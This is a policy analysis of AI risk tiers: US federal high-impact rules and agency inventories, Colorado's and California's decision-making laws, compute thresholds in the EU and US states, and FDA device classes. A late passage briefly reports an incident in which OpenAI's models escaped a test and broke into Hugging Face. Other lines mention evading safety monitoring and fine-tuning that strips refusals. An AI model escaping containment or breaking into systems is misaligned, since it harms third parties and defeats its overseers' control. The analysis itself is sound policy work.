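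Some experts want a different test. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that "principal basis" was an extremely narrow definition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, argued that officials could more easily tell whether AI is part of a decision-making process than whether it is the principal basis for the decision. That test would probably be clearer, but it would also cover software that finds a file or corrects spelling in a decision letter. Colorado and California have struggled with similar wording in their "substantial factor" tests.

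### What agencies gain from each label

A high-impact label creates work for agency staff and may delay a tool that managers want. If the agency fails to meet the required practices, it must stop using the tool. The chief AI officer is supposed to both oversee the risks and promote AI, and a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer only for tools already in the high-impact tier, so a decision to leave a tool out may get no second review.

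Agencies also face pressure to classify too much AI as high-impact. An official who uses AI in hiring and is later accused of bias will be glad to have followed the stricter rules. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies were too often assuming that any AI in hiring was high-impact, and that the memo was meant for the "overly cautious" ones. In Brookings' interviews, federal technologists also described a culture of risk aversion. A cautious agency may not adopt a useful tool, and inventories don't record that loss.

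An agency that finds the practices too burdensome can rebut the presumption, call the tool a pilot, seek a waiver or retire it. Rebutting the presumption requires only a written note to the chief AI officer and a published summary. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and annual renewal. Agencies rebutted the presumption 110 times in the 2025 inventory, but FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not rate as high-impact. When agencies published compliance plans in 2025, none confirmed granting a waiver, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025).

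One would expect that pattern if officials chose the option that took the least work, but also if the list were too broad and most of the 110 rebuttals were correct. Finding out which explanation is right would require reading the justifications, and some agencies do not give any.

### The April 2026 deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the minimum practices for every high-impact use or stop using it. AI Analytics found that, in the inventories published shortly before the deadline, agencies had left each safeguard field blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses and had reported an established appeal process for only 16. These figures overstate the problem, because agencies had to fill in the fields only for fully deployed tools and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. But Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85%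 lacked some of the required information.

The 2024 scheme seems to have made more progress by its own deadline. Martorana reported that, as of 16 December 2024, more than 80% of the uses in the tier had impact assessments and more than 70% had independent evaluations. But the Justice Department had not yet filed its inventory, so these percentages exclude one of the largest users of AI in the tier.

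FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the 2026 deadline. Veterans Affairs had filled in all the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact tools and had moved four others back to development or retired them. Labor had paused or dropped whatever did not comply, leaving one high-impact tool, which removes personal information from documents. NASA said its single high-impact tool had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and its one deployed high-impact tool did not yet meet all the requirements. Commerce, Transportation, Justice, Health and Human Services and Homeland Security had posted no update.

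The deadline therefore corrected some over-classification, since tools like the Energy Department's Copilot assistants left the tier. But it gave agencies the same reason to downgrade dangerous tools as to downgrade harmless ones, because any downgrade ended the duties at once. Agencies had also had more than a year to prepare, because they had been working on similar practices since March 2024, as Anex-Ries pointed out.

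### How mistakes come to light

The inventories are the main way for outsiders to spot errors. OMB's reporting guidance lets agencies withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but they may not do so to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. Anyone can compare successive versions of an inventory, as journalists and researchers have.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows what such a comparison can reveal. It posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found several changes:

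- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and deleted the safeguard entries it had already completed.
- The department also downgraded a visa database that immigration officers search with facial recognition to detect fraud. It explained that the tool was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision.
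- ICE moved a licence plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and removed its safeguard entries. Pilots are exempt from the practices.
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The public inventory had previously shown it as still in development.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, the only upgrade.

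The visa database is the hardest of these to judge. Finding an applicant's file gives an officer little basis for refusing a visa. But if a facial match suggests that the applicant has used another name, the officer may refuse largely for that reason, and the presumption list covers both visa risk assessments and fraud detection. The department's reason fits the search function better than the face matching. Tom Bowman, a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that every downgrade should at least have a written reason. He was more troubled by the travellers' tool, for which DHS had done the safeguard work and then erased the evidence.

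Other checks are weaker. The annual review covers waivers, which agencies hardly use. It no longer covers rebuttals, as it did under the 2024 rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied the inventories and found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 AI uses in 2024, up from 571 the year before (GAO, 2025). These counts track growth, but an auditor would have to examine individual tools to find the misclassified ones.

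*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS has since also given its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in a directive that took effect in September, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objected that these waivers would have no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to waivers of the minimum practices for high-impact AI, but they would not cover waivers of DHS's own prohibitions.

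## Colorado and California: two state rules narrowed by their authors

Federal officials ask whether an AI tool is the principal basis for a decision. Colorado and California have their own tests, which apply to private businesses, of how much a machine contributes to a decision about a person. Both states narrowed their broad initial tests before enforcing them, which exempted some harmless tools and some dangerous ones.

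### Colorado's broad test of 2024

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed an AI system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The bill defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms.

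A substantial factor had to meet three conditions:

- An AI system generated it.
- It assisted in making the decision.
- It was capable of altering the outcome.

The third condition is easy to meet because it concerns what a tool could do. Suppose a property company uses a chatbot to summarize each applicant's references, and a manager reads the summaries before choosing a tenant. If the chatbot left out a good reference, the manager might choose someone else. The chatbot is therefore a substantial factor, even if its summaries have always been accurate.

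The company would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and tell applicants about the system in advance. It would also have had to give rejected applicants an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

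### Exempting technologies by name

A test this broad reaches ordinary office software. The act defined AI as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which fairly describes many spam filters. If a spam filter discards an emailed job application, the applicant loses the chance at the job. Lawmakers therefore listed 18 kinds of technology that were not high-risk, including spam filters, spreadsheets, calculators, spell-checkers, databases and AI-enabled video games. They also exempted narrow procedural tasks and tools that detect patterns in past decisions, much like two of the four conditions in the EU's filter.

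But the list of technologies exempted nothing, because it did not apply to any technology that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A spreadsheet was high-risk only if it met that test, and then it got no exemption. Paragraph 1a of the EU's rule on safety components has nearly the same flaw. The list may still have reassured some firms, and a court might have taken it as a sign that lawmakers did not want "substantial factor" to cover routine uses of office software.

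The list also left out tools as ordinary as the ones it named, such as translation and document search. A longer list would not have solved the deeper problem that a technology's name is a poor guide to its risk. A spreadsheet can add up a budget or score loan applicants. An exemption that lapses whenever the tool matters to a decision adds nothing to the main test, but one that never lapses would cover the spreadsheet that scores loan applicants.

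### Delay and replacement

The House passed the act by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Its duties were due to start on 1 February 2026.

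Attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 regular session, and Polis called a special session that August. One bill would have replaced the act with rules on "algorithmic decision systems", according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. After six days the Democratic majority settled for delaying the act until 30 June 2026, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported.

The main complaint was cost. Polis worried that the act would be expensive for businesses and for state and local governments, according to the law firm Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Lisa Frizell, the Senate minority leader, argued that it deterred technology companies from coming to Colorado and had driven some away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. These claims are hard to check because the duties had not started and companies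 choose locations for many reasons.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the act in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days later. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, clearing the legislature on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

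The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and rewrites the 2024 provisions and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The repeal takes effect on the same date, and the new law does not separately postpone the old duties, so those duties seem to have begun on 30 June 2026 and to last until the end of the year. They have had little practical force because only the attorney general, Phil Weiser, can enforce them, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that he confirmed his office would not do so that summer.

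### What the 2026 act covers

The new act regulates automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, which computes an output from personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The duties apply only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

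| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that infer how to generate outputs | Any technology that computes outputs from personal data |
| Role in the decision | Assists, and is capable of altering the outcome | More than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome |
| Fields | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Exemption by name | 18 entries, which lapse if the tool is a substantial factor | 14 entries, which do not lapse |
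| Main duties of deployers | Reasonable care, risk programme, yearly impact assessment, notice, explanation, correction, appeal | Notice, explanation, correction, human review, record-keeping |
| Businesses with under 50 employees | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |

The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" lets a firm argue that its tool makes no difference in practice. An audit like that of the visa software could therefore help a provider in Colorado, though it would not help one in the EU.

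The list of exempt technologies now has real effect, and it exempts a spam filter that discards job applications. Lawmakers saw the danger with spreadsheets and exempted only those that need human analysis and use no machine learning or large language models, but they set no such limit on databases. A company that sells software for matching candidates to jobs therefore has a reason to call it a database.

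The act also exempts tools by function, including those used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for human review. This probably exempts the chatbot that condenses tenants' references. That is reasonable if the manager also reads the references, but a summary can determine the outcome when nobody reads the original, as with the clinical summaries at Veterans Affairs.

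Another exclusion covers activities relating to fraud prevention technology. If software wrongly flags someone for benefit fraud and an office stops the payments, that person may have no right under the act to an explanation or review. The employment category now covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a tool that ranks freelancers for a contract seems to fall outside it.

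The new act is broader in two respects. It covers an old-fashioned scoring formula that involves no AI, and it has no exemption for small businesses, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out. The loss of the exemption matters less than it appears to, because it freed small businesses from the risk programme, the impact assessments and a public statement on their websites, and the new act requires none of these from anyone. Small businesses already owed notices, explanations and appeals under the 2024 act, so their main new duty is to keep records for three years.

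As with the federal rules, lighter duties make over-classification cheaper but also prevent less harm. A firm that wrongly treats a harmless tool as covered has to post a notice, keep records, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". But the explanation won't show a rejected applicant that the tool rejects older applicants more often, and the firm no longer has to check for this. State anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new act divides the fault between developer and deployer, but someone has to suspect discrimination before suing.

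Lawmakers regulated some uses separately in the same session. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, lists new laws on AI in psychotherapy and on AI that health insurers use to review treatment. These specific laws avoid some of the difficulty of defining influence in general, but they help only with uses that lawmakers have already noticed.

### Proving that a person decided

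The new act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by regulation. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, proposed two standards for deciding when a factor is more than minimal. Both would presume influence in some cases and let the firm rebut the presumption. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the presumption would arise if:

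- the output limits the options, sets a threshold, or ranks, scores or classifies the person;
- the decision-maker reviews it, or it screens the data that the decision-maker sees; and
- it is consistent with the outcome.

The second standard looked easier for firms to satisfy, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), and the department chose it for a revised draft in October. A firm can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

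In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce welcomes the choice but objects to the third condition. The rule would presume that the software influenced the decision even if a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. The objection is sound, and it applies most often to the most accurate tools, because they usually agree with a careful reviewer. But the firm has records of how it reached the decision and the rejected applicant has none, so it makes sense for the firm to carry the burden of proof. Reviewers could write down their own assessment before they see the score, which would be strong evidence of independence.

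The securities industry trade body SIFMA (2026) wants the rules narrowed further, and asks the department to accept that software does not materially influence a decision when it only flags cases for human review. This is reasonable if a person then examines each case afresh, but less so if reviewers treat a flag as a sign that something is wrong. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) calls Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's and asks for a tighter one.

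Consumer groups think the draft is already too lenient. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay submitted joint comments in October, and EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. Their concern is plausible, because whether a system is covered depends largely on records the deployer creates. Authorities will probably examine few of those records, because the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act in 2026–27, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

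The cost of the rules to businesses is also unclear. Crenshaw complains that the department has published no quantitative analysis, and asks for one along with at least twelve months to comply. Without an estimate, nobody can say how much money the narrower wording saves in Colorado, or whether the savings justify exempting tools such as the fraud software.

### California's higher bar

California's privacy agency, which regulates automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy law, too narrowed its rules between a 2024 draft and the final 2025 text. The draft covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, while the final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The final rules also take effect on 1 January 2027.

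Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". For a person to count as involved, three things must be true:

- The person knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The person reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The person has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

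California's rules cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits, which Colorado includes. They apply only to decisions to provide or deny a service, while Colorado also covers some differences in price and terms. They also leave out most smaller companies. A business is covered if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

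California's rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's but impose heavier duties. Businesses must tell people in advance how the technology works, what role a human plays in the decision and what happens if they opt out. They must generally offer either that opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. According to The National Law Review, the rules will probably require new internal review processes and documentation.

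A business in California can exempt itself from the rules by giving a competent person real control of the decision, which the EU does not allow. An advantage of California's approach is that the human control that removes the duties can itself prevent harm, much as a separate gas sensor can take a boiler's software out of the EU tier. But the business judges for itself whether its reviewer does any analysis. A reviewer who handles 300 files in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, and may still appear fully involved in the business's records.

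### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a large retailer with stores in both states receives 200 applications for a job. It could use AI in three ways. In the first, software ranks the applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 15. In the second, the recruiter reads all 200 applications with a score beside each one. In the third, the software gives no scores, and the recruiter reads a short AI summary of each application instead of the application.

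| Rule | Reads only the top 15 | Reads all 200 with scores | Reads only summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado, 2026 act and October draft rules | Covered | Presumed covered if the score matches the outcome, unless the firm shows independent review | Probably exempt |
| California, 2024 draft | Covered | Covered if the recruiter relies heavily on the scores | Probably covered |
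| California, final rules | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter does a proper analysis | Arguably covered |

All four versions cover the first recruiter, since the software alone rejects 185 people, but they protect those people differently. Under Colorado's new act, rejected applicants can ask for a human review if it is commercially reasonable. California doesn't require an opt-out or appeal if a business uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The retailer would still have to notify applicants. If the software also predicted how long each applicant would stay in the job, the exception would probably not apply, because length of stay isn't the same as ability.

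The second recruiter's tool is the hardest to classify. If the scores don't affect the recruiter's decisions, Colorado's 2024 act over-classified the tool. But someone who sees a score of 92 before reading an application may read it more generously, and California's final rules could then miss an influence that the recruiter doesn't notice. Colorado's new act handles this case better, as long as lobbying doesn't remove the presumption and someone checks the firm's evidence.

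Colorado's rule handles software that summarises applications less well than California's. If the summary leaves out a forklift licence that the job requires, the applicant loses the job just as surely as with a low score. Colorado's exemption depends mainly on the tool's function, so the retailer probably has no duties to that applicant under the act. California's test is whether the recruiter considered other relevant information, and a recruiter who never opened the application did not.

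## A tier drawn by a number: training-compute thresholds

Rules for hiring or lending software depend on how much a tool influences a decision. That test does not suit a model like GPT-4 or Claude, which can write code, draft letters and answer chemistry questions. For the most powerful of these general-purpose models, the EU and several US states instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

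### The EU's line at 10²⁵

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them, though a general chatbot can also be high-risk because of how its provider markets it. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider: documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and summarising the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. Systemic risks include threats to safety and fundamental rights, and loss of control over the model.

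Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

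A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Article 52 lets its provider argue that the model exceptionally poses none. The argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). It is unclear whether any provider has succeeded. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include test results and the number of users. It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act.

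### What counts toward the total

Under the Act's preamble, the cumulative total includes compute used for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), later fine-tuning, and generating artificial training data. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe two ways to estimate it. A provider can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, or from the model's architecture and the amount of training data.

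For a typical language model, the architecture method gives about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company cannot find out the original training compute, a third of the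 10²⁵ threshold applies instead.

The threshold of a third of the original compute spares the thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents. But a small amount of fine-tuning, far below that threshold, can strip out a model's refusals to help with weapons or malware. A regulator would then have to rely on the wording about systemic risk instead.

### The 10²⁶ line in US states

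California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets its compute threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones that cross the compute threshold have lighter reporting duties.

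New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models above the 10²⁶ line whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from those (trained on their outputs) at a cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, with a $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since passed its own law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

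Unlike the EU, California does not let a developer above the threshold argue that its model is harmless, or let officials designate a dangerous model below it. The Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Harmless models above the line

By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, plus 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. Developers announced four of the 33 in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 11 in the first half of 2025.

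Several of the 33 models are hard to see as systemic risks. Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, sits almost exactly on the compute threshold, and newer models have long outclassed it. The Saudi oil company Aramco built Metabrain for its own industry. Sora and Veo generate video, which can deceive people but does not help anyone write malware or make a pathogen. Even GPT-4, the most capable model in the world when it appeared in 2023, is now weak compared with newer models. Nobody has tested all 33 for dangerous abilities, so how many are over-classified is a matter of judgement.

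The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the tier as covering models that are among the most advanced at a given time or that have an equivalent impact. Old models should therefore leave the tier as the field advances, but a fixed compute threshold keeps them in it unless their providers apply to have them removed.

This kind of over-classification is probably cheap for now. Training a model of this size cost tens of millions of dollars in 2024, so its developer can usually afford to comply, and one risk process can cover several models. Over-classification will matter more as computing gets cheaper and smaller firms exceed the threshold. In a separate study of model counts, Epoch AI concluded that regulators using a compute threshold would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

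### Powerful models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. An Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of the models.

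If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California and needs a risk plan, but its models under 10²⁶ do not count as frontier models, so it needs no release report for them. The same models may well be in the EU's tier, because its threshold of 10²⁵ is much lower. The EU's threshold thus tends to err by including outdated models, and California's by leaving out current ones.

Better algorithms are the main reason that training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1, and V3 matched or beat Llama on many tests. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a tenth of Llama's total and a third of the EU's threshold.

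Distillation widens the gap between training compute and capability. A small model can acquire much of a large model's skill by learning from its answers. Under California's wording, the large model's training does not seem to count toward the small model's total, because the small model is not a modified version of the large one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations because of their size, yet both are much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

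Extra computation at run time can also improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 use it to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed training compute from test scores, but did not do so for these models because the extra run-time computation distorts the relationship between the two.

### How fast a fixed line drifts

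*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁶ training operations today to reach some dangerous level of skill, a developer could reach the same level with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The number of operations needed would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

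Other estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress differ widely. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, and warns that a fixed compute threshold will miss strong, efficient models while still catching old, inefficient ones. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests the gain may be sixtyfold per year for developers catching up with an existing model. A critic replied that this figure depends on models like Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms. The wide gap between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with that objection.

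| Estimate | Gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 years 5 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress* | 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Whether regulators should keep lowering the line depends on the tier's purpose. If the tier is meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger, the line should fall as algorithms improve, but if it is meant to catch the most advanced models, the line should rise as leading developers train with more compute, much as the US government raised its export threshold for supercomputers. Article 51 directs the Commission to adjust the number to "reflect the state of the art" and mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient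 hardware, which can be reasons to move the line in opposite directions. A line based on danger seems better for risks such as help with biological weapons, because a model that can do real harm does not become safer when a stronger one appears. But society can adapt to some dangers, for instance by patching the software flaws that an older model could find, so even that line need not fall as fast as the table implies.

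### The case for keeping the number

A compute threshold is easy to apply, and developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. The Act's preamble relies on this. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, training takes so much planning that providers should know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. A regulator who learns of a model before its release can ask for safety work while there is still time to do it. California's department must likewise favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know early whether the law covers them.

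Outsiders cannot easily verify the number, though. Epoch AI gives no figure for several of the 33 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when it tested its method of estimating compute from test scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan's disclosure showed outsiders had overestimated how much compute recent Claude models used. Checking the number properly requires the developer's records, but it is still easier than checking a claim that a model is harmless.

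A training-compute threshold works best as a first screen for choosing which models to examine more closely. The EU uses it roughly this way, but California and New York use it more like a final test.

### What the replacements would get wrong

One alternative is to measure the model instead of its training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text. Pachocki wanted to slow the most advanced work, but a legislator could use the same measure to define a tier. Unlike a count of operations, it would account for better pretraining algorithms.

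But a limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores only 137, so the limit could catch it and miss the more capable o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic obtained the scores with different evaluation settings, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large.

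Kaplan would rather combine a capability score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade safety monitoring and a measure of how much it speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no test measures ability on a scale where each extra point means the same improvement. This objection is less damaging for legal thresholds than for forecasting, because a threshold only needs to rank models correctly. Lewis also warns that tests measure something related to capability but not identical to it, which does matter for a threshold. A general score could over-classify a model that is excellent at mathematics and translation but no help to an attacker, and miss a specialised biology model with a poor overall score.

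Tests for specific dangerous skills would be more accurate than a compute threshold. But they come after training, when the developer may already be using the model internally, and a developer that runs its own tests could choose ones on which its model scores low.

Lawmakers could instead regulate companies by size. A revenue test alone would cover a bank with a small customer-service model and miss a new laboratory that has raised billions but sold nothing. SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers that have crossed the compute line, so it excludes the bank but still gives the laboratory lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, warning that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

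The training cost of a capable model changes over time, as its training compute does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, well below the $100 million threshold in New York's original bill, although it was among the best models of 2024. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI development would be harder to avoid by training one model efficiently. It would over-classify a large company's minor models, but regulators could limit the duties to its few most capable ones. This seems a good complement to the compute threshold, especially for California, because it would cover Anthropic's strongest models however little compute each one took.

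California may go further. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. Those standards would cover dangerous models trained with little compute, but they would also cover a three-person firm with a parcel-sorting model unless the legislature limited them in some other way.

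## Soft contact lenses and other devices held in too high a class

Most AI tiers are too new for anyone to have measured what they cost or prevent. Medical device regulation has a longer record. The FDA has changed the requirements for hundreds of device types since 1976, so researchers can compare what happened before and after each change.

### How a harmless device reaches Class III

By law, Class III is for devices that support life or pose a potentially unreasonable risk, and whose safety no lesser set of controls can assure. But a device can land there without anyone checking it against that definition, because Congress sorted many devices by their date and history. The D.C. Circuit's *Contact Lens Mfrs. Ass'n v. Food & Drug Admin* (1985), a federal appeals court ruling, describes three rules:

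- Device types already on sale when the law took effect, on 28 May 1976, stayed outside the classes until the FDA placed them.
- A later device went into Class III unless it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale in a type outside Class III.
- A device that the FDA had been regulating as a new drug, known as a transitional device, went into Class III automatically.

Placing new kinds of devices in Class III by default is a reasonable precaution, since nobody yet knows how they fail. The default also applies to fewer devices than it might seem to. Rogers reports that only about 2% of the FDA's product codes are in Class III, presumably because most new products resemble an older one. But resemblance is a poor guide to risk, since a simple device unlike any older one starts in Class III, while a riskier device that resembles an older one can start in a lower class.

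### The ways down

FDA's *Reclassification* explains that to move a device to a lower class, the evidence must show that the lower class's controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The FDA does not have to find the device harmless. This test is easier to meet than the EU's for taking a use off its high-risk list, which requires that the use no longer pose any significant risk.

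| Route | Devices covered | Who starts it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification on new information | Types the FDA has already classified | The FDA or any interested person | Proposed order, expert panel, public comments, final order |
| Reclassification of post-1976 devices | Types in Class III by default | The FDA, a manufacturer or an importer | If the FDA starts it: proposed order, optional panel, comments, final order |
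| Reclassification of transitional devices | Former "new drugs" still in Class III | The FDA, a manufacturer or an importer | If the FDA starts it: proposed order, optional panel, comments, final order |
| De Novo request | New devices of low to moderate risk with no equivalent on sale | The manufacturer | Request to the FDA, with a 120-day review |

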